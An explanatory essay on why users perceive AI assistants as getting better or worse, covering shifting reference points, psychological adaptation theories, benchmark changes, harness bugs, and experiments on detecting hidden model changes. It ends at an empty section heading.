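# How people judge short-term progress in AI, and how reference points shape the judgement

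## What people compare when they say AI has improved

Users judge whether an AI system is getting better or worse by comparing its answers with a level of quality they have in mind. This reference point may come from last month's model, a rival product or an advertisement. It changes with experience, which makes progress over weeks or months hard to judge by impression alone. A user can sense a decline in a system that hasn't changed, or miss a real improvement.

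In autumn 2026 many users of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, complained that it was getting "dumber". Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reported a poll of readers of the technology website Android Authority, in which over 60% of more than 1,200 voters said that Gemini had become worse in recent months. Among voters who use Gemini, the share was just under 65%. Nearly a fifth had noticed no decline and 14.6% could not tell, according to Centrum.cz's *Google má problém*, a Czech report on the same poll. Readers chose whether to vote, and those with a grievance had more reason to, so the figures do not show how common the complaint is among all Gemini users. The figures also do not show what caused the complaint.

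A user who says that an assistant "got dumber" may be describing any of these:

- the system changed, and its answers are worse than they were
- the user's standard changed, and answers that used to please no longer do
- the user now asks for harder things, and the system fails at them more often.

For some Gemini users, the system did change. *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (Walker, 2026) explains that Google cut back what its cheaper plans include on 9 October. Subscribers to AI Plus, at $4.99 a month, lost the Pro models and kept only Flash and Flash Lite. Free users lost the newer models, while subscribers to the two more expensive plans kept what they had. An AI Plus subscriber who found Gemini weaker at the end of October may have been right.

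It is also plausible that users' standards changed. Google's best model was doing well on tests in those same weeks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from the results of many AI tests. This was the closest Gemini had come to the leading models since February, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were still ahead. Anyone who had been using one of those would have come back to Gemini expecting more. Centrum.cz reported that one Android Authority reader had once thought Gemini competitive but now preferred Claude for his work. His remark is equally consistent with Gemini getting worse and with his expectations rising because of Claude.

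Nobody recorded what the voters had been asking Gemini to do, so we can't tell whether their requests had become harder. A person who used an assistant to tidy up emails in spring may be giving it a forty-page contract to check by autumn. They will see more mistakes even if the assistant hasn't changed. Prompt adaptation is the change in what users ask, and how they ask it, as they learn what a model can do.

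The three explanations can all be true of one person at once. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that a declining product and a rising standard lead to the same complaints, and that people can rarely tell which is happening from ordinary use. Complaints from a crowd are even harder to interpret, because the people complaining this month may not be the ones who complained last month.

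### Perceived quality and the reference point

A simple relation keeps these explanations apart:

impression = perceived quality − reference point

Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 100 (the numbers here are invented). In March, a user perceives the quality of an assistant's answers as 70 and is used to 60. The user's impression is the difference, +10, and the user is pleased. By September, the user has spent time with better models, and the reference point has risen to 75. The assistant's answers are still at 70, so the impression is now −5. If the vendor had meanwhile improved the assistant to 73, the impression would be −2, and the user would still be less happy with the assistant than in March even though it had improved.

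Harder requests affect the impression by lowering perceived quality, from which the user's standard is subtracted. If the standard stays at 60 but the new tasks bring perceived quality down from 70 to 58, the impression falls from +10 to −2, even though neither the system nor the standard has changed.

Perceived quality depends partly on the user. Someone who starts checking an assistant's references will find errors that were always there. Chen and colleagues treat both this closer scrutiny and a higher threshold for what is acceptable as changes in the judge, since either one makes the person harder to satisfy. Closer scrutiny therefore belongs with the changed standard, even though it lowers perceived quality in the formula. Nobody can measure these values for a real user. The formula is useful mainly because it makes people who report a decline specify which term they think has changed.

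The reference point is often the last model the person used. A programmer who switches to a new release, for example, will tend to compare it with the one they used the week before.

People may also compare a new AI product with an older one they remember. Google shut down Google Assistant, its earlier voice assistant, in September 2026 and moved its users to Gemini. *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders* (Walker, 2026) reports a poll from the following month in which only 13% of voters called Gemini an improvement. About 42% called it a step back, according to Centrum.cz, which describes users having trouble with phone calls, timers and spoken directions, all tasks the old assistant was meant to handle. A model may write good software and still fail to set a timer, so comparing Gemini with Google Assistant reveals little about Gemini's abilities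 as a language model. Former users also have to make that comparison from memory now that Google Assistant is gone.

People can judge an AI product against a rival, as the reader who left Gemini may have done with Claude, or against what its maker promised. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported that when OpenAI began to release the model in September 2026, it said that the model meaningfully approximates "artificial general intelligence". The term usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. A buyer who believes that claim will be annoyed by mistakes they would have forgiven in a product sold as a writing aid.

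Finally, some people compare AI with human experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, advertises "Professional outputs that match industry standards", a claim an accountant could test by comparing the model's spreadsheet with one from a competent colleague. Professional standards probably change more slowly than expectations about software do. A user who judges models by a professional standard may therefore see steady progress where a user who compares each model with the last sees very little, even if they agree on what the new model can do.

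### Absolute and relative judgement

People make an absolute judgement when they rate one thing against a standard they have in mind, for example "this summary is a 7 out of 10". They make a relative judgement when they see two things together and choose the better one, for example "the summary on the left is better".

Judging a single answer depends more on the reader's reference point than choosing between two answers to the same request does. If A and B are the perceived quality of the two answers and R is the reader's reference point, the reader's impressions are A − R and B − R. The difference between them is (A − R) − (B − R) = A − B, so R cancels out. A demanding reader and an easily pleased one can therefore choose the same answer, provided that they notice the same strengths and faults. Chen and colleagues base their prediction about relative verdicts on the same idea, that people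 can choose between two visible answers without a standard held in memory.

A buyer can't tell from a relative judgement whether either answer is good enough to use, and a model can win every comparison against a poor opponent. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompt and vote. They can make a relative judgement by choosing the better answer or declaring a tie, or an absolute one by voting "both are bad".

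A model's name can still influence a judge who sees two answers side by side. Someone who has read that a model is the best in the world may look for reasons to prefer it. A blind comparison hides which system produced each answer. For example, a colleague might paste the two answers into a document, label them 1 and 2, and reveal which is which only after the judge has chosen. Chatbot Arena similarly shows the models' names only after the vote.

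### Models, product names and the software around them

To tell whether a system has changed, a user first has to know what "the system" refers to. A frozen model is a version that does not change, such as gpt-4-0314, a dated snapshot of GPT-4 that OpenAI published as fixed. Models with published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can also serve as frozen models, because anyone who keeps a copy of the weights keeps the same model.

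Most people never choose a snapshot. They open ChatGPT or Gemini, and each name is an alias, which means the vendor can change the model behind it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the June 2023 version of ChatGPT's underlying model gave markedly different results on some tasks from the version released three months before. The model may even differ from one request to the next, so two people who say they use Gemini may be talking about different models. Gemini can choose a model according to how demanding the request is, and some paying users who reach a limit continue on the lighter Flash-Lite, as Centrum.cz notes.

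A model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its standing instructions (the system prompt), default settings, memory handling and tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers, is a harness for the Claude models. In spring 2026 its users began to complain, and a senior director at the chip maker AMD wrote that Claude had "regressed" too far to be trusted with complex engineering, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Some users suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose.

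Anthropic investigated and confirmed a decline, which it traced to its own software. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. Programmers who used the same models directly, without that software, were unaffected. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the models were not to blame. This is the vendor's account of its own mistake, but it shows how users can correctly notice that a product has got worse and wrongly blame the model inside it. Freezing the model would not have helped these users, because the changes were in the software around it.

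Users had already accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in the second half of 2023, and OpenAI denied any significant change after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The wording of a complaint does little to show whether the harness has a fault or the person complaining has changed.

### What a benchmark measures

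A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Terminal-Bench-Science, for instance, consists of 70 scientific research tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. A model that completed 35 of them would score 50%. A reader's reference point, such as being used to models that score 10% or 90%, would affect whether they found 50% impressive, but it would not change the score.

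Some benchmarks include a human standard. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, scores a change to a program by whether the program's maintainer would accept it. But that standard is part of the test, so it does not change when a particular user gets used to better software.

Benchmarks can change in other ways. On 27 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. It added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three. A model's scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so a reader who overlooks the version number could think a model has improved or worsened when only the test has changed. The firm published a list of the changes, whereas users get no notice when their own standards change. It also launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time.

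The Epoch Capabilities Index has a milder form of the same problem. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together as new results arrive, so a model's score may shift slightly even if it hasn't been retested. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate those models' abilities. A user's own tasks may also be nothing like those in the index, so Gemini 4 Argon's score of 166, for example, doesn't indicate whether Gemini will place a phone call from a car.

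### The older "AI effect"

People were revising their opinion of AI as it advanced long before chatbots existed. In her book *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described a pattern known as the AI effect, in which people stop treating the solution to a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked in 2002 that people tend to dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand how it works. Chess is the usual example. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute-force calculation, without understanding.

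Adaptation, the movement of a person's reference point towards what they have recently experienced, changes how good a system seems, whereas the AI effect changes what people count as intelligence. A chess player may think a program superb and still deny that it is intelligent, and an office worker may call an assistant intelligent while complaining that it has got worse since August. The AI effect is not always an error. Some philosophers argue that people who reclassify a solved task are drawing a real distinction, having learned from the machine's success that the task needed less intelligence than they supposed. Their argument does not affect whether an assistant writes better reports than it did two months ago.

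### How quickly the leading model changes

Adaptation matters over such short periods because new models arrive often. Epoch AI looked at which model scored highest on its index at each point after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, becoming the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

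The count includes every increase in the score, however small. Some gaps between successive leaders are within the index's margin of error, and Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the steps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a new flagship model within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026): Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points.

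Few users switch models every time the lead changes. If each leader lasts seven weeks, the lead will change three or four times between January, when someone settles on a model, and July, when they wonder whether it has got worse. If they tried a newer model or watched a colleague use one, their reference point may well have changed even if their own model has not.

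## How reference points form and move

In the 1940s, psychologists began studying how people's standards move, using simple things such as weights and lights. They later turned to income, illness and shopping. Little of this work concerns AI, but it yields definite, sometimes conflicting, predictions about what happens to a person's standard when the things they judge keep improving.

### Adaptation level

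The American psychologist Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory in the 1940s and set it out in full in his 1964 book, *Adaptation-Level Theory*. He had people lift weights and describe how heavy each one felt. The same weight felt heavier after a run of light ones than after a run of heavy ones. Helson concluded that people average their experience into a neutral level, the adaptation level, and judge each new thing by how far it is above or below that level.

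The average combines the things a person is judging, the background they appear against, and the lingering effects of earlier experience. Helson gave each a weight and averaged their logarithms, because people are more sensitive to ratios than to absolute differences. People notice an extra 100 grams far more easily on a 200-gram object than on a 2-kilogram one. For someone reading a chatbot's answer, the background might be a rival's answer in another window, and the earlier experience might come from every chatbot they have used. Nobody has measured these weights for AI users.

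An average of hundreds of answers should barely change after one brilliant answer, but should change considerably after three months of better ones. The average also covers the whole category of models, so using one model can change how a person judges another.

S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, objected that people in such experiments may only be changing how they use words. Someone can speak of a large mouse and a small elephant without being confused about which animal is bigger. The same doubt applies to ratings of AI. A user whose rating of an assistant's reports fell from "excellent" in March to "mediocre" in September may now get less from reading them, or may be saving "excellent" for something better.

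### The hedonic treadmill

In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied Helson's idea to happiness. They argued that an improvement in someone's life pleases them for a while, until their reference point catches up and they feel much as they did before. This became known as the hedonic treadmill.

The best-known evidence came in 1978, when Brickman and two colleagues questioned 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday events, which *Subjective functions* (2025) cites as an example of adaptation. But the paralysed group averaged only 2.96, so *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) goes too far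 in saying that major life events had a negligible effect on happiness. Brickman and his colleagues questioned each group only once, so they did not observe anyone adapting.

Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon revised the theory in 2006, drawing on surveys that had followed the same people for years. They found that most people settle at a level of well-being above neutral, that this level differs from person to person, and that it can change permanently. Some people who lost their jobs, for example, did not fully recover their earlier satisfaction with life. People also adapted at different rates to the same event, and their pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and overall satisfaction could change independently of one another.

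*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found a similar split between measures in a month-long experiment, which compared AI that sought a relationship with the user and AI that avoided one. In the first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking AI more engaging by 11 percentage points, but its appeal declined with continued exposure. Participants' ratings of how helpful their AI was, given after each conversation on a scale from 0 to 100, stayed stable. A user may therefore find an assistant less appealing after a month but just as useful, so anyone collecting opinions should ask about the two separately.

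### Where a model stands among the others

Allen Parducci, another American psychologist, thought that an average left out too much. In his range–frequency theory, published in 1965, a rating depends on where a thing lies between the worst and best examples a person has in mind, and on how many of the examples it beats:

range value = (quality − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

rank value = (rank from the bottom − 1) ÷ (number of examples − 1)

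rating = w × range value + (1 − w) × rank value

The weight w says how much the range matters compared with the rank, and experiments have often put it near one half.

If a user knows five models, with qualities of 20, 35, 50, 60 and 70 on an invented scale from 0 to 100, the model at 60 has a range value of (60 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20) = 0.80. It ranks fourth from the bottom, so its rank value is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Weighting the two values equally gives a score of 0.78. If a year later the user knows models at 40, 60, 75, 85 and 95, the same model has a range value of 20 ÷ 55 = 0.36 and a rank value of 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, which gives a score of 0.31. On a scale from 1 to 10, its rating would fall from about 8 to just under 4.

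| Models the user has in mind | Range value | Rank value | Rating of the model at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 35, 50, 60, 70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 40, 60, 75, 85, 95 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 20, 60, 62, 65, 70 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 50, 60, 70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last two rows of the table show how a model's rating can fall even though the best model has not improved. With models at 20, 60, 62, 65 and 70, several rivals have slightly overtaken the model at 60. It is still far above the worst and close to the best, but it now beats only one of the others. With models at 50, 60 and 70, the user has forgotten the two weakest. Someone who has forgotten how bad early chatbots were no longer has the examples that made a middling model look good.

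Range–frequency theory concerns absolute judgements, not choices between two answers seen side by side.

### Losses and expectations

Falling below a reference point seems to matter more to people than rising above it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. In 1992 they estimated its strength by having 25 graduate students choose between gambles for money. For the typical student, a loss weighed about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

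Suppose, for illustration, that the same ratio held for AI. A user whose assistant was 10 points above their reference in March and 5 points below it in September would feel the surplus as +10 and the shortfall as −11.25. The shortfall would feel slightly stronger than the surplus despite being half its size.

Loss aversion could also make a neutral update unpopular. If an update makes half of a user's answers 5 points better than they are used to and the other half 5 points worse, average quality hasn't changed. But the gains count as +5 and the losses as −11.25, for an average of about −3.1. The vendor could then receive more complaints than thanks.

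The figure of 2.25 comes from gambles for money, which are very different from judging software, so it should not be taken literally here. More closely related evidence supports the direction of the effect: Chen and colleagues cite 1993 research on satisfaction in which quality that fell short of expectations weighed more heavily than quality that exceeded them.

Kahneman and Tversky usually used what a person already has as the reference point. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people instead use what they recently expected to get. Under this theory, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 would feel a loss, even if they earned less than $50,000 the year before. The AI Plus subscribers who lost Gemini's Pro models in October would feel a loss under either theory, because they had the models and presumably expected to keep them.

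The two accounts predict different reactions to an improvement announced in advance. If the reference is past experience, users feel a gain when the better model arrives, however widely the vendor advertised it. If the reference is what people expected, a user who foresaw exactly this improvement feels no gain from it, though Kőszegi and Rabin also count the direct benefit of getting better answers. On this second account, a model that improves less than its maker promised can disappoint users who have never had anything as good.

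In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, an expectation can also be a range of possibilities, and the person compares what they get with each one. Suppose a user thinks a new model is equally likely to be at 70 or at 90, and it turns out to be at 80. That is a gain of 10 compared with 70 and a loss of 10 compared with 90, and the loss counts as −22.5. The average of the two is −6.25, so the user is a little disappointed even though the model matched their average expectation.

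Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people's expectations are realistic, which is doubtful for buyers who have just read that a model approximates artificial general intelligence.

In 1980 the marketing researcher Richard Oliver argued that customer satisfaction depends on the level a customer expected and on whether the product turned out better or worse than that. High expectations therefore make a shortfall more likely, but they also pull the customer's opinion up towards the expected level, especially if the product's quality is hard to judge. A famous name can raise ratings in this way.

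Some evidence suggests that surprise affects how people feel from moment to moment. *Subjective functions* describes a 2014 gambling experiment in which players' reported well-being depended strongly on how recent results had differed from what they expected.

### A simple model of a moving reference

The simplest rule for how a user's reference point moves is that it closes a fixed fraction of its gap to current quality each month. *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI* (Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra, 2025) uses the same rule. The version here illustrates the effect of steady progress, and nobody has fitted it to data.

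Let Q be the quality of the models someone uses, R their reference point and a the fraction of the gap that closes in a month:

next month's R = R + a × (Q − R)

The user's impression is the gap, D = Q − R. After a month of adaptation, (1 − a) × D of it remains. If quality also rises by g points over the month, then:

next month's D = (1 − a) × D + g

The gap stops changing when D = (1 − a) × D + g, which gives D = g ÷ a.

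If quality rises by 2 points a month and the user's reference point closes a quarter of the gap each month, the gap settles at 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 points. This holds whether the models are at 50 or at 90, so the user's impression depends on how fast the models are improving, not how good they are. If progress doubled to 4 points a month, the gap would settle at 16 points. If progress stayed at 2 points a month but the reference point closed only a tenth of the gap each month, the gap would settle at 20 points.

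If progress then slows from 2 points a month to 1, the gap shrinks from 8 to 7 in the first month and to 6.25 in the second, and eventually settles at 4. The user is less impressed each month even though the models keep improving, and could easily conclude that AI has stopped improving or is getting worse.

Users judge an unchanging product even less favourably if they keep up with other models. In the following example, the newest models improve by 2 points a month while one product stays at 60.

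| Month | Newest models | User's reference | Impression of newest models | Impression of the unchanged product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52 | +8 | +8 |
| 4 | 68 | 60 | +8 | 0 |
| 8 | 76 | 68 | +8 | −8 |
| 12 | 84 | 76 | +8 | −16 |

Without any change in its answers, the product goes from pleasing the user to disappointing them in just over four months.

This depends on the user's exposure to newer models. For someone who used only the unchanged product, the gap would shrink from 8 to 6 to 4.5 and then slowly to zero. Under the model, they would come to find the product ordinary but not bad. So in an office where everyone has the same assistant, staff who try new models at home may judge it very differently from staff who don't.

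Real users don't fit this model exactly. For example, they may adapt to speed faster than to accuracy, and an advertisement can raise their reference point overnight. The model also has the reference point adjust in the same way whether answers improve or worsen, although people may get used to better answers more easily than to worse ones.

### A proposal about satisfaction with AI

Ganuthula and colleagues make a further proposal, that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of a system's capability:

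satisfaction = k × log(capability) + b

Here k and b depend on the circumstances. Under this formula, each doubling of capability adds the same amount of satisfaction, so going from 10 to 20 pleases users as much as going from 40 to 80. The paper predicts a growing "satisfaction gap" between what AI can do and how much users appreciate it. It also predicts that early excitement will give way to diminishing returns and a plateau, with an occasional revival when a system can do something new.

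The logarithmic formula predicts that an unchanged assistant will stay equally satisfying indefinitely, because satisfaction in the formula depends only on current capability, while the updating rule predicts that its appeal will wear off. The formula produces diminishing returns even if nobody adapts. It doesn't produce a plateau if capability keeps doubling, because every doubling adds the same amount of satisfaction.

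Anyone testing the formula would also first have to decide what it means for one model to be twice as capable as another. The Epoch Capabilities Index does not define this, because its scale is arbitrary.

Ganuthula and colleagues collected no data. They describe their model as "heuristic in design but not empirical in support", and they label their graphs hypothetical. The evidence they cite is weak. One study found that people used ChatGPT less after eight months, but use can fall for many reasons, such as the end of a university term. In another, users preferred GPT-3.5's answers to their original requests over GPT-4's answers to reworded ones. The rewording may explain that result, and the study did not track satisfaction over time. Ganuthula and colleagues also cite a 2021 article as evidence that satisfaction with AI assistants levels off, but it examined whether people can tell machine-written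 text from human writing.

One of their suggestions is that a vendor might raise satisfaction by occasionally letting performance drop and then restoring it, because users would feel relief. This seems to contradict the theory they base it on. With loss aversion of 2.25, a drop of 5 points counts as −11.25. Even if users got fully used to the worse service, restoring it would count as only +5.

The general idea of adaptation is plausible, but it needed a test in which people kept judging an AI that didn't change. Chen and colleagues later ran one using votes from Chatbot Arena and found that people judged unchanged models more harshly over time.

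### How fast references move elsewhere

Nobody has measured how fast AI users' reference points move, but researchers have measured this in other areas. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked them to decide whether each was blue. For some of the 21 students in the analysis, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, the share fell from 50% in the first 200 dots to 6% from the 351st dot onwards. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

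The shift appeared again in an experiment with 39 students, even though the researchers had warned those in the changing condition that blue dots would become less common. In another experiment, with 91 students, the researchers asked some to stay consistent and offered some of those a chance of a $10 bonus for doing so. The instruction alone did not reduce the shift. Adding the bonus seems to have reduced it, but did not remove it. The shift was about the same whether blue dots became rare gradually or all at once.

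The researchers found the same pattern in more complicated judgements. In an experiment with 48 students, those who were shown fewer threatening faces over time began to see neutral faces as threatening. People reviewing 240 proposals for scientific studies started to reject ambiguous ones as unethical once clearly unethical proposals became rare.

Levari and colleagues also reversed the dot experiment. When they raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, the students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. This is the closest parallel to AI. A user may stop counting borderline answers as good if good answers become common, or start counting them as bad if bad answers become rare. Either change would make the user judge answers of the same quality more harshly. But a session with coloured dots is very different from months of work with an assistant, and the students had little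 reason to care whether a dot was blue.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching visually for something rare usually miss a larger share of it, because they become more reluctant to say they have found it. A reviewer checking an assistant's work for mistakes might therefore become stricter as mistakes become rare, or start to overlook them. The experiments with dots and faces don't show which is more likely.

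People's sense of what weather is normal shifts over years. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted by people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The study counted tweets about the weather in each county each week, and compared that week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season. But in cold conditions, a week 3 °C colder than that average no longer attracted extra comment once the county had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. People appeared to base their idea of normal weather on what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. They seemed to get used to unusual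 heat faster, though that estimate was less precise.

Moore and colleagues also measured people's mood from tweets that did not mention the weather. Unusually cold weeks, and unusually hot and humid ones, were associated with more negative tweets, and this effect did not fade even after five to ten years. People had stopped remarking on the weather, but it still affected their mood. Similarly, users may stop mentioning strengths or faults of an assistant that still affect their work every day.

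The researchers then applied their moving baseline to 40 simulations of the 21st-century climate, assuming high emissions. On average, 26% of years were colder than people would have expected, even though the climate warmed a great deal. A moving baseline follows the trend so closely that ordinary variation can hide the trend. The same could happen with AI. If a user's reference point is only 8 points behind the models they use, a week of unusually hard tasks that lowers perceived quality by 10 points will feel like a decline.

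People get used to small pleasures much faster than to weather. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* describes an experiment in which students chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object. Their happiness with the sticker fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days. In another experiment, people's enjoyment of pictures fell by 1.75 to 7.75 points over six ten-second viewings.

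These speeds range from minutes to years, so we can't assume that any of them applies to AI. Some of the difference may come from how often people encounter what they are judging. The third week of January comes once a year, so people experience it only five times in five years of cold Januaries. Someone who uses an AI assistant thirty times a day has more experiences than that in a single morning. If repetition matters more than elapsed time, a heavy user's reference point could move within weeks while an occasional user's takes a year, but no study has tested this with AI.

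### How memory can exaggerate progress

A rising reference point hides progress, but memory can also lead people to see progress that never happened. Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed this in 1984 with students who had signed up for a study skills course. They randomly assigned some to the course and put the rest on a waiting list. All the students rated their study skills beforehand and, about three weeks later, tried to remember those ratings.

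The students who had taken the course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. Those who had taken the course also reported more improvement and expected better marks, but their marks were no better. They had expected the course to work, and they saw improvement by remembering their earlier skills as worse.

Someone who pays for a model upgrade is in much the same position. Suppose the old and new models' answers both rate 70 for quality. A buyer who now remembers the old answers as a 60 will see a 10-point improvement, because the reference in the formula for impressions has fallen.

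A new version number might create a similar impression even when memory plays no part. *The Revision Bias* (2019) presents eleven studies in which people thought things were better because someone had revised them, even when they had not objectively improved. In the earliest study, MBA students revised their CVs. A vendor that announces "an improved model" may benefit from the same tendency.

People sometimes remember the past as more like the present than it was. In 1987 Cathy McFarland and Michael Ross had people rate themselves and their dating partners twice, two months apart. Those who had come to think better of their partner remembered their earlier opinion as more favourable than it had been, and so underestimated the change. Ross later suggested that people reconstruct the past from their beliefs about how things develop, so that those who expect change remember more of it than those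 who expect stability.

Two colleagues could therefore use the same assistant from March to September and remember March differently. The one who follows news of each release might remember a clumsy tool that has since become good, while the one who thinks the releases are mostly marketing might remember a tool much like today's. If they had saved answers in March, they could compare those with September's instead of relying on memory.

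## How well people notice a change without a controlled comparison

Few people save an assistant's old answers, so most have to judge from ordinary use whether it has changed. In experiments, people judged change fairly well when a system's accuracy rose or fell steadily on a simple task. They did badly when researchers switched the model without telling them. Experienced programmers were also wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

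### A hidden change of model

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice when the model behind a product changes. They recruited 252 people online to identify faces in portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight trials, a participant saw a portrait and a list of similar faces found by a face-recognition model, and looked for other photographs of the same person. The list came from either a Microsoft model released in 2017 or one released in 2021, chosen at random. Nobody told the participants which model they had or when it changed.

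The newer model was much better at this task. In the researchers' own tests, it found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one, and ranked them higher. It also returned an average of 20 faces instead of 378.

From the second trial onwards, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous trial. They were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. They correctly identified 57.0% of the cases where the model had changed, but only 38.4% of those where it had not.

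When the model had stayed the same, participants said that it had changed 61.6% of the time (100 − 38.4), slightly more often than the 57.0% when it really had changed. This suggests that the 57.0% reflects a tendency to answer "different" in either case, rather than a weak ability to spot changes. The percentages also imply that the model changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so someone who answered "different" every time would have been right more often than the average participant.

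The screen showed participants the number of results in both trials, how long each search had taken, and their own accuracy ratings, all of which could have helped them notice a change. For some participants, the researchers had also made one model slower, with a delay of 12 seconds instead of 3 to 5. Neither the delay nor the number of results significantly affected whether people thought the model had changed. According to Mohanty and colleagues, participants relied mainly on how accurate the results seemed.

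Comparing results across trials was a poor guide to the model's quality, because the portrait usually changed between trials. Some portraits had correct matches in the database and others had none. A participant who found two matches in one trial and none in the next couldn't tell whether the model was worse or the portrait was harder.

### Why the average detected the improvement

Participants also rated the model's accuracy in each trial on a scale from −100 to 100. Although they could not tell whether the model had changed, they gave the new, better model an average of 33.6 and the old one 18.3, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

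This is possible because averaging removes much of the variation that confuses an individual. Each rating depends on the portrait and the participant's strictness, as well as the model. The paper's test result implies that the standard deviation of the ratings (their typical distance from the average) was about 56 points, much more than the 15-point difference between the two models' averages. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of the new model would be higher than a random rating of the old one only about 58% of the time.

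The uncertainty in the difference between two averages shrinks as ratings accumulate:

uncertainty ≈ 56 × √(2 ÷ number of ratings of each model)

A participant who rated each model four times would be left with an uncertainty of 56 × √(2 ÷ 4), or about 40 points, which is far too much to reveal a 15-point difference. The experiment produced about 1,000 ratings of each model, which reduces the uncertainty to about 2.5 points. (The figure for one participant is somewhat too high, because part of the 56 points comes from differences between people in how they use the scale.)

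The averages were informative because the researchers assigned the models at random, so both models got a similar mix of portraits and raters. Vendors usually replace a model for everyone at about the same time, and a difference between ratings from before and after may then come from changes in users' tasks or standards.

With the new model, participants also spent about 17 seconds less on each search and scrolled through about 12 fewer faces. They found 62.6% of the correct matches in their lists, up from 56.1%, while the share of their identifications that were correct stayed at about 81%. The gain in matches found is modest, and the researchers did not adjust their results for the number of tests they ran. The gain may understate the benefit, because it leaves out correct matches that never appeared in a list, and the old model missed more of those. An office that counts finished work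 or errors may likewise detect an improvement that none of its staff has noticed.

### Explanations from regular users

Mohanty and colleagues also studied ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits. In April 2023 the site added the new model alongside the old one, and users could switch between the two sets of results for the same portrait. Over two weeks, each of the ten investigated ten photographs and kept a diary. They chose the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19.

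These users knew which model was new, so some may have preferred it because of a placebo effect. Those who preferred the old model did not necessarily think it was more accurate. One user enjoyed searching its long lists because a match might appear far down.

Their theories about how the models worked conflicted. One user thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought the old one used a wider range of features. Two suspected that the old model was influenced by hats, and one concluded that the new model could read words attached to the photographs. Some found the old model slower. Both models took equally long to return results, but the old one gave users more faces to look through.

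Anyone investigating complaints about an assistant should therefore ask for examples of bad answers and give little weight to users' theories about what the vendor did.

### A steady rise or fall in accuracy

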